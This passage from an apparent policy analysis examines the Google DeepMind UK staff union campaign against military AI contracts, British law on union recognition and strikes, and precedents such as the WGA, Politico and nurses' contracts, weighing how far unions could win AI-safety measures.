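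Access is also a much smaller concession than recognition. Prospect can now talk to employees, but Google has no duty to bargain with it, and Prospect is not one of the unions in the DeepMind application. Its arrival could help the campaign by making union membership seem normal to engineers who have never considered it. It could also draw away people who want a union but don't want one associated with protests about Gaza.

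### What the staff are asking for

The campaign has made five demands, four of which appear in Nolan's report of the May letter. The fifth, on jobs lost to automation, appears in Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in UK Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals* but not in the CWU's statement of 20 May, so it may be a lower priority.

| Demand | Closest sample demand | Would it reduce the risk of losing control of AI? |
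|---|---|---|
| An end to use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries | 6, no military sales | Only where the risk comes from weapons |
| Return of the pledge against AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms | 6, no use in weapons | Only where the risk comes from weapons |
| An independent ethics oversight body | 4, an oversight body with staff seats | Possibly, depending on its powers |
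| An individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds | 2, a right of refusal | Only if people use it to decline risky research |
| Assurances about redundancy through automation | None | Not directly |

The demands mainly concern military use. The CWU summed up the aim in May as "an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military", according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). The demand for a right of refusal also came from this concern. The organisers told Steinhorn that they particularly want to be able to withdraw from work that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately, automate killing or carry out surveillance.

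The staff don't mention loss of control, engineered pandemics or the other catastrophes that worry many AI safety researchers in their demands. They also don't ask for more time to test models, or for a ban on releasing a model that fails its tests. Google could agree to the whole list and still release a model that had failed a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, unless the ethics body had the power to stop the release, which the published demands don't specify. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might seek a place in the company's ethics reviews, its deployment decisions, or even on Alphabet's board. A place in deployment decisions would be the most useful of these for safety.

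The two sets of concerns overlap on weapons that act without a person in charge. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October, objected that its military contracts didn't require human oversight of automated decisions to kill. Google told the New York Times in April that AI should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". That statement doesn't specify how much oversight is appropriate, and according to Nolan, the Pentagon deal allows use for "any lawful purpose".

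The focus may be narrow for a practical reason. A contract with a named army is a fact, so colleagues can sign up to a campaign over it even if they disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI workers in the United States seemed more worried about existential risk than about war contracts, and that this might be enough to start a union movement there. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a union at OpenAI or Anthropic could make quite different demands. The London organisers hope that those companies' British staff will copy their methods.

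Some demands also require decisions from people who won't take part in the negotiations. Google, not its London lab, holds the contracts with the Pentagon and the Israeli government, and executives in the United States would decide whether to withdraw from them. Local managers could more easily grant employees the right to refuse work, since they assign it.

### "Pay, hours and holiday"

Even if the unions win their ballot, Google may still refuse to discuss which contracts and technologies staff work on. When it turned down voluntary recognition in May, it described the request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). By December, employees told Steinhorn, the company's legal argument had become that staff could negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over contracts or technologies.

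This can hardly have surprised the unions, who had used almost the same words themselves. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks employees to support collective bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays", the three subjects that compulsory recognition covers under British law. The campaign's FAQ even includes a question about whether those subjects are too limiting.

A ballot win would therefore oblige Google to negotiate over much less than the organisers tell colleagues a union is for. The two sides could agree to bargain over more subjects, but Google has refused to recognise the unions voluntarily even for the narrower set required by law. A yes vote would give staff elected representatives, regular meetings and a formal right to negotiate pay. The representatives could raise the Pentagon contract at those meetings, but Google would not have to negotiate over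 it.

That may still be worth having for some employees. A union that wins better pay can recruit colleagues who don't care about military contracts, and a larger union is harder to ignore on other issues. But people who joined to stop a war may lose patience if talks about annual leave take two years.

### Research strikes

Staff can also apply pressure by withholding their work. The CWU said in May that the wider campaign against Google's military contracts would include protests and "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini, Nolan reported. There is no public sign that a research strike has taken place.

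Liguori tried something similar on her own. She stopped work the day after Google announced its classified deal with the Pentagon in April, using a mix of sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). One person's absence doesn't put much pressure on Google, and she was entitled to the leave. A group of employees who stayed at work but refused to work on Gemini would be breaking their contracts, so their legal position would be much weaker.

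Supporters think DeepMind would find a strike very hard to withstand. They told Steinhorn that the company hasn't made layoffs in years because it worries so much about losing people, and that models change so fast that a new recruit's training may be out of date by the time it ends. Liguori argued that systems such as Gemini need constant maintenance and that their makers "cannot afford strikes". She added that a strike was not close.

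All of these judgements come from people who want the union to succeed. Google's Gemini engineers in the United States could take over some of the work. Some employees told Steinhorn that they need to organise now, before companies can say that automation has made researchers replaceable too. A short refusal just before a major launch would probably hurt more than a long one at a quiet time, but it would need several hundred people to act together, and so far the campaign has shown only that it can hold a members' vote.

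One DeepMind researcher described staff influence to Nolan more modestly, saying their leverage had never been very direct. It had come from pointing out a problem and making a controversial project more difficult for the company until it was no longer worth pursuing. To get Google out of its Pentagon deal, staff would have to make the deal much more difficult for the company than staff had made Project Maven.

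### The lifelong ban on criticism

The campaign's supporters can point to one change in late 2026, when DeepMind revised a contract clause that had barred researchers from ever criticising the company. It is doubtful how much the union had to do with the revision.

Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI that routes power through electricity grids more efficiently. She began to doubt the company when she learned about its Nimbus contract with Israel. In the third week of October 2026 she resigned and sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human". Biddle contrasts her with researchers who have left other labs because they fear that AI will turn against humanity. But her letter went beyond military work, and in it she called racing to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea".

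She also published the terms of her contract, which barred her from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind, even after she left. She told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the clause, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Liguori says she looked into other frontier labs and found no clause as restrictive. OpenAI had softened its exit agreements after a similar scandal two years earlier.

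Another DeepMind researcher resigned over military work the same month, and the two departures led British colleagues to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Many found the same clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that dozens joined an internal discussion, where some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. Staff also petitioned managers to remove the clause, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

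This argument was more closely related to AI safety than any of the union's demands. Researchers feared that the clause could stop them from warning the public about dangerous technology. One told the Washington Post, which broke the story on 3 November, that people often learn about AI's harms only because an employee speaks out.

Google made concessions in stages. An executive told staff that the company didn't apply the ban to people who had left. A spokesperson then said that Google had recently rewritten its contracts for new employees so that the ban ended when they left. Existing contracts didn't change, and employees objected to relying on the executive's word. If the clause was unenforceable, one said, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". British law protects whistleblowers, including former employees, only if they meet certain conditions, and an engineer may not know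 in advance whether a particular warning qualifies. By 1 December, Steinhorn reported, Google was also considering amending the existing contracts.

The timing suggests that publicity prompted Google to change the contracts. The unions had been organising for about 20 months and had been in formal contact with Google since May, but the clause was not among their published demands. The change to existing contracts came up only after Liguori had spoken to the BBC and the Washington Post had published its story. Steinhorn credits her public campaign. Google did not say exactly when it rewrote the contracts for new staff, so it might have done so before she resigned.

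The union may have helped in less visible ways. Liguori had taken part in the campaign before she left, and colleagues who had spent months organising together may have found it easier to compare contracts and petition managers. Google also had an incentive to settle a popular grievance before staff voted on a union. But the influence seems to have run mainly from the grievance to the union campaign. Current employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may have made management more cautious in dealing with the organisers.

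If Google amends the old contracts, staff will have a firmer commitment than most open letters have won. Google dropped its weapons pledge without asking anyone, but it would normally need each employee's consent to restore the lifelong ban in their contract.

It would still meet only part of the first sample demand. The new contracts no longer ban former employees from criticising Google, but Google has not promised to let current employees criticise it in public or to protect those who do. A researcher who thought the next Gemini model was unsafe could therefore say so freely only after resigning, and would by then have lost access to the model and their vote in the ballot.

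## What British law lets a union bargain and strike over

British law lets a union strike over more subjects than it requires an employer to bargain over. If the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) compels a company to recognise a union, the company must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. The union can strike over those subjects and also over discipline, the allocation of work and other conditions of employment. In the United States, the subjects an employer must bargain over largely match those a union can strike over. The difference in Britain matters most for the right of refusal, which an employer can decline to discuss but staff may be able to strike for.

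### From application to ballot

The rules on compulsory recognition are in Schedule A1 of the 1992 Act. The CAC's guidance *Statutory Recognition* explains how they work for applications received since 30 October 2026, including the one from Google DeepMind's staff. A panel of three decides each case, with one member who has experience of representing employers and another who has experience of representing workers.

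The panel first decides whether to accept the application. The employer must have at least 21 workers, and at least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit must belong to the union (120 people in a unit of 1,200). The employer has five working days to list everyone who was in the unit on the day of the application. If the employer disputes the union's figures, a CAC official compares that list with the union's own and reports only the totals. People who join the unit later don't count in this test and can't vote, so a company can't dilute the union's support by hiring.

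Another union can wreck an application. If two unions with enough members apply separately for units that share even one worker, and the panel has accepted neither application, it must reject both. It must also turn down an application if the employer already recognises another independent union for anyone in the unit. According to Stan, Prospect hopes to sign up enough Google staff to seek recognition itself. It could therefore do the DeepMind campaign real harm by moving too early. (Unions that apply jointly, as the two at DeepMind have, must show that they will cooperate.)

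After accepting an application, the panel gives the two sides 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't agree, the panel has up to 10 working days to decide. The unit must above all be compatible with effective management. The panel also considers where people work, what their jobs have in common, what each side wants and whether the decision would split the workforce into small units.

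British law has no equivalent of the American rule that excludes managers. A safety researcher with a veto over launches could therefore belong to the bargaining unit, though the employer might object. The union branch behind the DeepMind campaign is already in such a dispute at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The British staff's formal employer, Safeguard, wants to exclude managers, lawyers and human resources staff because they might have conflicts of interest. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) argues that managers would work under the same terms and should help to shape them. The union applied on 6 August and expected a decision on the unit by 20 November.

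The standard periods from application to ballot add up to 14 weeks, but a panel can extend most of them.

If more than half of the unit already belong to the union, the panel normally grants recognition without a vote. It must still hold a vote if, for example, a significant number of members credibly say they don't want the union to bargain for them. In 2025–26, the Central Arbitration Committee recorded 16 recognitions without a ballot and 11 ballots.

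A union that loses its ballot, or withdraws after the panel has accepted its application, can't apply again for much the same unit for three years. That is a long time in AI, so organisers who doubt they have enough support should probably withdraw before acceptance, which leaves them free to reapply.

### What the Employment Rights Act 2025 changed

Most of the new Act's main changes to recognition and strikes were in force by December 2026:

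| Change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shorter strike notice, of 10 days, and strike mandates that last 12 months | In force since 18 February |
| Protection from unfair dismissal for the whole of a lawful strike, instead of 12 weeks | In force since 18 February |
| No need to show in advance that most of the unit would probably support recognition | In force since 6 April |
| No need for 40% of the unit to vote for recognition | In force since 6 April |
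| A right for unions to seek access to workplaces | In force since 30 October |
| A duty on employers to tell workers that they may join a union | Expected on 1 January 2027 |
| A membership test below 10% | Not in force |

The two April changes remove what were often the hardest parts of an application. Unions no longer need petitions or similar evidence of majority support, according to the CAC's notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke says ministers can also lower the membership test to as little as 2% after a consultation. In a unit of 1,200, that would be 24 people.

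The access right covers employers with at least 21 workers, and a union needs neither recognition nor a minimum level of support to use it, according to CMS's *Trade union access rights*. Irwin Mitchell's *Trade union access* (2026) adds that unions can use it to recruit but not to organise industrial action. An employer that keeps refusing risks a fine of up to £500,000.

Separate access rules apply once the CAC accepts an application. The union has five working days to ask for access to the staff who might vote. *Employment Rights Act* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the union should then get a meeting of at least 45 minutes at least once every five working days. Neither side may threaten or bribe voters. A union that complains no longer has to prove that the employer's conduct was likely to change anyone's vote. If the employer defies an order to put things right, the CAC panel can declare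 the union recognised.

### A vote among 1,200 people

A union now wins its ballot if most of those who vote support it. Under the old rule, described in the CAC's *Part I Guide for the Parties* (2017), it also needed the support of at least 40% of the whole unit, which meant 480 votes in a unit of 1,200.

| For | Against | Result now | Result under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151 | 149 | Recognised | Not recognised, 329 votes short |
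| 301 | 300 | Recognised | Not recognised, 179 votes short |
| 479 | 100 | Recognised | Not recognised, one vote short |
| 480 | 470 | Recognised | Recognised |
| 590 | 610 | Not recognised | Not recognised |

The old rule gave opponents a reason not to vote. In the third example, the union would have lost despite winning almost five votes to one, but it would have won if two abstainers had voted, one on each side. Once about 80% of the unit voted, the 40% requirement made no difference, because any majority would meet it.

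A ballot that met the DeepMind organisers' target, a turnout above half with most voters in favour, could therefore have failed before April 2026 but would succeed now. But a union that won by 151 votes to 149 would be in a poor position to threaten a strike, whatever its legal rights.

### What the employer must then discuss

After a union wins recognition, the two sides have 30 working days to agree on how they will bargain. If they can't, the CAC tries to help them agree and, if that fails, imposes a procedure, which a court can order either side to follow. The procedure requires the employer to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not to concede anything. The employer must also consult the union about training.

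None of the six sample demands is on the default list, although a dispute over testing deadlines might involve hours, which are. The union can still raise them all. British law has no counterpart to the American ban on insisting on permissive subjects, so the union could insist on a safety clause, though whether the employer listens depends on how much it fears a strike.

### What makes a strike lawful

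Someone who organises a strike is encouraging workers to break their contracts, and an employer can normally sue over that. The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* protects a union that acts "in contemplation or furtherance of a trade dispute", provided it has held a proper ballot and given notice. Without that protection, the employer can ask a court to stop the strike, and employees who take part are much easier to dismiss.

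A union doesn't need recognition to call a lawful strike. Recognition is on the Act's list of subjects for a trade dispute, so DeepMind's staff could strike over Google's refusal to recognise their unions.

The strike ballot is a separate vote, open only to the union members the union plans to call out on strike. Chambers' *Employment Rights Act 2025 industrial action guide for employers* said that at least half of them had to vote, but that the government was expected to repeal this rule in August 2026. A cautious union would aim for that turnout anyway. Voting may have become easier, because electronic ballots were due to start on 25 August, according to Blake Morgan's *Employment Rights Act 2025 timeline updated and trade union consultation outcomes published*.

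### The Cup Final and South Africa

In 1977 BBC staff threatened to block a satellite broadcast of football's Cup Final because it would reach South Africa and their union opposed apartheid. In *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, because the staff objected to who would see the match and had no disagreement with the BBC over their own terms of employment.

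Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that BBC staff could have asked for a clause, or an informal understanding, excusing them from any broadcast that viewers could receive in South Africa. If the BBC had refused to grant it or to negotiate, he said, "that might be a trade dispute". AI staff want a very similar right of refusal.

The BBC staff lost under a fairly generous test. The *Trade Union and Labour Relations Act 1974* required only that a dispute be "connected with" terms and conditions or another listed subject. The 1992 Act is stricter and requires the dispute to relate "wholly or mainly" to such subjects. Judges consider the underlying reasons for a dispute as well as the event that triggered it.

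### A tanker at Milford Haven

Five years later, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, cast doubt on how far Denning's suggestion could go. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) was campaigning against ships that sail under foreign flags to avoid higher wages. In July 1978, tugboat crews at the Welsh port of Milford Haven refused to help a Liberian tanker, the *Universe Sentinel*, leave. The ship was stuck for 11 days, until its owners signed the ITF's agreements and paid $80,000.

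In *Universe Tankships Inc. of Monrovia v International Transport Workers Federation (Marine)* (1982), the House of Lords had to decide whether the federation's demand that shipowners pay into a welfare fund was legitimate pressure. The fund paid for welfare and recreation in ports around the world, for seafarers of all nations. By the time the case reached the Lords, the owners wanted back only $6,480, which was $162 for each of 40 crew members. The judges ruled for the owners by three votes to two because the payment had no connection with the crew's terms of employment.

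Lord Cross, who was in the majority, warned against taking Denning too literally. According to a digest of *Universe Tankships*, he said that a union can't turn a dispute that "in reality has no connection with terms and conditions of employment" into a trade dispute by demanding that the employer write something into its contracts.

This is awkward for a union that wants to protect the public. A clause in every engineer's contract saying "the company will not release a model that fails its tests" would look like the welfare payment, because it would mostly benefit people who don't work for the company. Denning's clause would have changed what the BBC could order its own staff to do, so Cross's warning applies less strongly to it than to a release ban.

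### Teachers who refused to teach a pupil

A 2003 case gives more support to a right of refusal. A south London school had expelled a boy for violent and abusive behaviour, but he won reinstatement on appeal. The headteacher told staff to teach him, and their union backed them when they refused. The boy's lawyers argued that nobody disputed the teachers' terms, which required them to follow reasonable instructions, and that the only question was whether this instruction was reasonable.

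Barnett (2003) reports that the Lords found this argument compelling on a literal reading of the Act. They still rejected it, unanimously according to The Independent, and held that a dispute over what workers have to do was a dispute over their terms and conditions. Thompsons Solicitors' *P v NASUWT (Court of Appeal,9 May 2001)* reports that the Court of Appeal had already said it would be odd to count disputes about the state of a classroom but not disputes about overtime, the number of pupils or whom a teacher must teach.

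An engineer who refuses to adapt a model for a missile system is also disputing an instruction. But the engineer's objection is moral, whereas the teachers objected to having to share a classroom with a boy they considered dangerous. The Lords' reasoning doesn't seem to depend on that difference, though a judge who disliked an AI strike might treat it as important.

Other rulings show that a wider political argument need not defeat a union's case. The Court of Appeal found that a dispute over Westminster council's plan to transfer staff to a private company was predominantly about the staff's terms and conditions, the Law Gazette reported. The High Court case *Learning & Skills Council v The Public and Commercial Services Union* (2004) arose from government plans to cut public-sector jobs. The union asked a public body for six guarantees, copied almost word for word from a letter to the head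 of the civil service. The body replied that it had no plans to cut more jobs and called the dispute a sham.

The judge refused to stop the strike because an employer's statement that it has no plans to do something is not a promise not to do it. An AI lab therefore couldn't necessarily end a dispute over protection for critics by saying it had no plans to punish them. But the judge also treated each side's thinking as evidence of whether a real dispute existed, so an AI company's lawyers would read everything the organisers had written.

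### Two research strikes

A court would probably stop a strike by union members at DeepMind who refused to work on Gemini until Google cancelled its Pentagon contract. They would be in much the same position as the BBC staff, but would face a stricter test. The contract is with a foreign government, and the 1992 Act covers a dispute about events abroad only if the outcome is likely to affect the strikers' own employment in one of the listed ways. Google could also argue that a trade dispute has to be between workers and their own employer, and that its American parent company signed the contract.

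Suppose the members ask for a clause that lets each of them decline military projects without penalty. Google refuses, they vote to strike, and the union gives 10 days' notice. Denning's remarks and the teachers' case support the members. Google would quote Lord Cross and show the judge the campaign's statements about ending military use of the company's AI.

A judge might ask whether the staff would go back to work if Google granted the clause and kept the contract. If so, the dispute is mainly about their duties. Otherwise, the clause is a pretext. The union would help its case by pointing to someone managers had ordered onto a military project and accepting that Google could give the work to somebody else.

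The clause would also need careful limits. The Pentagon uses Gemini, so a right to refuse any work that might help the military could cover almost everything the Gemini team does. That would amount to a veto over the contract, and the union would face the same problem as in the first strike.

Even a union with a good case might be prevented from striking when it would have the most effect. Employers usually seek an injunction shortly before a strike, when a judge has time only to estimate how likely the union is to win at a full trial. The hearing in the 2004 case took place two days before the planned strike. If a union timed its action for the week of a model's launch and a judge stopped it for a month, the company would have released the model by the time the union won.

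Workers would lose pay even if their strike were lawful. If they refused only to work on Gemini and offered to do the rest of their jobs, they might lose all of their pay, because an employer can refuse to accept part of a job.

### The six demands

| Demand | Must a recognised employer bargain over it? | Could a union lawfully strike for it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protection for safety critics | No | Probably |
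| 2. Right of refusal | No | Probably, if it is the real aim |
| 3. Staff and time for safety tests | Only over hours | Probably for staffing; doubtful for a minimum period |
| 4. Independent oversight body | No | Probably not |
| 5. No release of a model that fails its tests | No | Almost certainly not |
| 6. No military sales or use in weapons | No | Almost certainly not |

A demand to protect critics has the firmest legal basis, since discipline is on the Act's list and a gagging clause is a term of the contract. But the promise of protection has to come from the current employer. XpertHR's *Industrial action* describes a 1998 ruling against hospital staff who wanted guarantees that would bind a future employer, including for people it hadn't yet hired. If a lab planned to move its safety team to a new company, the team could probably not strike to protect that company's future critics.

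A union could defend a demand on test staffing by comparing the number of tests per tester with the number of pupils per teacher, which the Court of Appeal gave as an example of a working condition. Smaller classes also benefit pupils, but that doesn't make class size a political question. A minimum testing period is harder to defend unless the schedule forces people to work long hours.

The Act also lists machinery for consultation over employment matters, so a union could strike for a committee to hear appeals from staff the company has punished over safety objections. The list does not cover a body that rules on the company's products and customers.

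Demands to ban unsafe releases and military sales have the weakest legal support, much as they do in America. A British union is still free to negotiate such bans with a willing employer, but, as is usual in Britain, the collective agreement alone would rarely be enforceable in court.

### Sweden and Germany

Swedish employers have to discuss far more with unions. Under the Co-determination Act (1976), an employer with a collective agreement must open negotiations with the union before it decides on any important change to its business or to members' working conditions. These talks can include a second round with the national union. The employer must normally wait until they end, and may have to pay damages if it acts first, but it can then decide without the union's agreement.

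A lab's first move into military work or the closure of a safety team might count as an important change. A new version of an existing model would more likely be ordinary business. The Act therefore covers some product decisions, but it gives the union only advance warning and a delay, not a veto.

German works councils, which employees elect separately from any union under the Works Constitution Act (1972), have vetoes over a narrower range of subjects. An employer needs the council's consent for overtime, for instance, or for software that can monitor staff, and a conciliation board settles disagreements. The employer does not need consent for decisions about its products. Companies with more than 100 permanent employees must tell an economic committee about their production plans, but the committee can only advise. A council at a German lab could hold up weekend shifts before a launch,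 which might delay the launch a little, but it could not forbid the launch or call a strike.

German courts have offered individual objectors more protection. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court heard the case of doctors dismissed by a drug company for refusing to help develop an anti-nausea drug. They feared that armies would use it to keep soldiers fighting in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when it assigns work, although it may still dismiss the employee if it has no other work for them.

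## Contracts that reached technology, products or the public

Employers can agree to far more than the law requires them to discuss, so signed contracts are a useful guide to what unions can win in practice. Most contracts that mention technology protect jobs and pay. A few go further, and one led the news company Politico to shut down an AI product that made glaring errors.

### Kickstarter's four-day week

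The union at Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site for creative projects, began with an argument about the product. In 2018 the right-wing outlet Breitbart accused Kickstarter of breaking its own rules on violence by hosting a campaign for a satirical comic called *Always Punch Nazis*. The Trust and Safety team, which judges what the site may host, had already cleared the comic. According to the Tech Worker Handbook, management overruled the team, then backed down when other employees objected. Some of those employees went on to help organise the union.

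Kickstarter employees voted for a union in February 2020. Their parent union, the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), said in *Kickstarter United Wins NLRB Election* (2020) that they wanted the company to live up to its progressive values. Within three months, Kickstarter announced it would lay off up to 45% of its staff, and the union's first agreement was about severance pay.

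Kickstarter United's first full contract, in 2022, guaranteed raises, banned intrusive monitoring and limited the use of contractors, according to OPEIU's *Kickstarter United Wins Historic First Contract* (2022). It covered 59 people, including trust and safety analysts, according to BoardGameWire's *Kickstarter workers celebrate end to 42 day strike* (2025). But none of the gains the union has announced gives those analysts a say over which projects the site hosts.

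When the contract expired in 2025, Kickstarter staff struck for 42 days and won their demands for a four-day week and better pay for the lowest-paid. Management must now justify any temporary return to five days and bargain before making it permanent, according to Graphic Policy's *Kickstarter United Ends its Six-Week Strike with a Victory* (2025). It must also consult staff if it makes significant use of AI in a way that affects their positions.

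The union may have asked for control over projects and failed to get it, or it may never have asked. Either way, the working week affects everyone in the bargaining unit and only a few people moderate projects, so the working week was more likely to sustain a six-week strike. A union at a frontier lab could also put working conditions ahead of control over projects, even if its founders organised over a military contract.

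After the union's victory, management fired some of Kickstarter United's most prominent organisers on 11 February 2026. The union called the firings retaliation, and Brooklyn's borough president said they broke the contract.

### Microsoft's principles for AI

ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, employs testers who look for faults in games before release, a job a little like that of model testers at an AI lab. Their union, part of the Communications Workers of America, negotiated a contract article on AI in December 2023.

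The contract article incorporates six principles that Microsoft had already published, including that AI systems should "treat all people fairly" (Insurance Journal, 2023). Microsoft promises to apply them to help employees achieve "productivity, growth and satisfaction", and the stated goal is that tools "benefit rather than harm workers". A tester would therefore have trouble using the article to complain that a Microsoft chatbot was unfair to customers, although the fairness principle on its own could apply to anything Microsoft sells.

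The article's more practical part requires Microsoft to tell the union when AI "may impact work performed" by its members and, if asked, to negotiate over the effects. If Microsoft doesn't comply, the union can file a grievance and may be able to take it to arbitration. No grievance over the article has become public. The article covers AI's effects on the testers' jobs but does not let them decide whether a game is ready to ship.

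Microsoft's neutrality did much to help the ZeniMax union get started. In 2022, when Microsoft needed regulators to approve its purchase of the game publisher Activision Blizzard, it promised to make it easier for staff to choose whether to unionise. It stayed neutral at ZeniMax, where the union won recognition in January 2023. Microsoft later agreed to let a group of contract workers join the unit, according to CWA's *ZeniMax Workers Reach Agreement with Microsoft on Contractors and AI*.

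Even with neutrality, the two sides took until mid-2025 to finish a contract. In the meantime, the testers held a one-day strike over remote work and outsourcing and voted to authorise a longer one. They won raises, minimum salaries and a policy on crediting testers in finished games.

### Hollywood's rules on AI scripts

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, proposed a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts and on training AI on its members' scripts. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology, according to a chart from the WGA (2023). The writers then struck for 148 days.

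Article 72 of the WGA (2023) agreement lets studios use AI to produce scripts, which the writers had wanted banned, but removes much of the saving. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite must pay at least the minimum for a whole new screenplay and tell the writer where the material came from. It can't count the AI as an author when deciding credits. The rule protects the writer's pay and credit, and audiences benefit only if it leads studios to start with a human writer.

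The agreement also gives writers a kind of right of refusal. A studio "may not require, as a condition of employment," that a writer use AI to write. This right covers only the use of the tool, so a writer can decline to use ChatGPT but gains no new right to turn down a film they find immoral.

On AI training, the two sides only reserved their legal rights. The Guild valued the deal at $233 million a year, compared with the $429 million it had sought and the $86 million on offer before the strike.

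The Guild can enforce the AI rules through arbitration, and each studio must meet with it at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss the studio's plans for AI. The Guild has used that clause to meet with every major studio, according to its magazine, Written By. But the meetings didn't settle the dispute over training AI on writers' work. In December 2024 the Guild wrote to the studios' chief executives, saying they had "done nothing to stop this theft" and urging them to sue AI companies, IBC reported. The contract didn't cover that demand, so the Guild resorted to a letter, even though it had recently been on strike.

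The WGA (2026) agreement added limited rules on licensing scripts for AI training. A studio that sells an outside company a licence to train a public, commercial AI system on writers' scripts must notify the Guild in writing. If the Guild asks, the studio must meet to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The Guild can't veto the licence, and the studio doesn't have to pay writers anything. The clause doesn't cover a system that a studio trains for its own use.

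The writers didn't strike this time. Ulaby (2026) reported in *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* that the talks took less than a month. The union's priority was its health fund, which will receive at least $321 million in extra contributions over the contract's term. In return, members will pay higher premiums and need higher earnings to qualify for cover. The Guild also accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three, after the studios had pushed for five, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*. Its rules on AI may therefore stay unchanged until May 2030, with no chance to strike for better ones before then.

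### The AI products Politico shut down

Journalists at Politico came closer to controlling a product. Their first contract, ratified in 2024, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that materially affect their duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025).

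Politico then launched two AI products without giving the notice. One published live summaries of political events, including the 2024 Democratic convention. The other, Report-Builder, generated policy reports for paying subscribers. Neither had a human editor, and both made mistakes. The union filed grievances in August 2024 and took the case to arbitration.

In November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that both products broke the contract. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". He could judge the AI's work against a definite standard, the one Politico set for its journalists. The two sides then negotiated a remedy, and in May 2026 Politico agreed to close Report-Builder and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

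The Politico case is the best precedent for the fifth sample demand, a ban on releasing models that fail their tests. Politico's contract required its products to meet an ethical standard, an outsider found that they didn't, and Politico withdrew them. Politico agreed to that standard even though it could probably have refused to bargain over it, since American courts largely leave editorial integrity to publishers.

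The case also shows how slow arbitration can be. Politico agreed to close the products about 21 months after the first grievances, long after the convention had ended. A frontier lab might replace a model several times in that period. A union there would need an arbitrator who could rule within days, or a clause that stopped the launch until the ruling.

A contract at the publisher Ziff Davis has a similar clause. The company may use AI to draft whole articles, but only "with the editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities", Nieman Lab reported. The union won the clause in July 2024, a week after a practice picket, and called off a planned walkout. Ziff Davis had announced plans to use a medical text generator, so the clause might protect readers from medical errors as well as bad writing. But it guarantees only that an editor will look at the text, and an editor in a hurry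 may miss a mistake.

### Patients per nurse

Nurses' unions have protected the public with a much older kind of clause, which limits how many patients each nurse must look after. The clause concerns workload, so American employers generally have to bargain over it, but it also affects how much attention each patient gets.

In January 2023, about 7,000 nurses struck for three days at two New York hospital groups, Mount Sinai and Montefiore. Both had already offered raises of about 19% over three years, and staffing was the main remaining dispute. The settlements strengthened staffing limits and let an arbitrator order a hospital to pay nurses who had worked short-staffed shifts. Within months, an arbitrator awarded about $127,000 to nurses in Mount Sinai's neonatal intensive care unit. Other nurses have struck much longer to win similar terms, including about 1,700 at Robert Wood Johnson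 University Hospital in New Jersey, who stayed out for four months in 2023.

The payments go to the nurses, not to the patients who had to wait, but they make understaffing more expensive. A union at an AI lab could ask for the same arrangement for model testers. The penalty would have to be much larger, because $127,000 would not deter a company trying to launch ahead of its competitors.

More recent clauses deal with AI in patient care. In 2025, University of California nurses negotiated a role in choosing and checking new technology, including AI. Nearly 15,000 New York nurses struck in January 2026, some for more than a month, and their settlements included safeguards on AI. These clauses have not yet produced a well-known arbitration ruling like the one on newborn care.

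The most useful AI clause for patients would probably protect nurses who use their own judgement to overrule software. For example, software might warn that a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and recommend a large amount of fluid. Under such a clause, a nurse who knows that the patient has a weak heart and that the fluid could be harmful can overrule the software and call a doctor without risking discipline. The hospital can still buy the software and use it on every ward.

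AI labs could adopt the same rule for model testing. If an automated system passed a model and a human tester disagreed, the tester could record the objection without fear of punishment. The nurse can change what happens to the patient, but the tester's objection would affect the release only if someone with power over it took notice.

### Bargaining for the common good

Teachers' unions have tried to win public benefits more directly. In "bargaining for the common good", a union draws up demands with parents, tenants or other outside groups, then presents them alongside its demands on pay. Supporters often cite the Chicago Teachers Union as the model. It was using the method before the name caught on in the mid-2010s.

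Chicago's teachers faced a legal obstacle much like the one AI staff would face. An Illinois law that applied only to their school district let the city refuse to bargain over class sizes and staffing. The union could lawfully strike over pay but not over these issues, so it campaigned for smaller classes and more school nurses while its pay dispute was still open.

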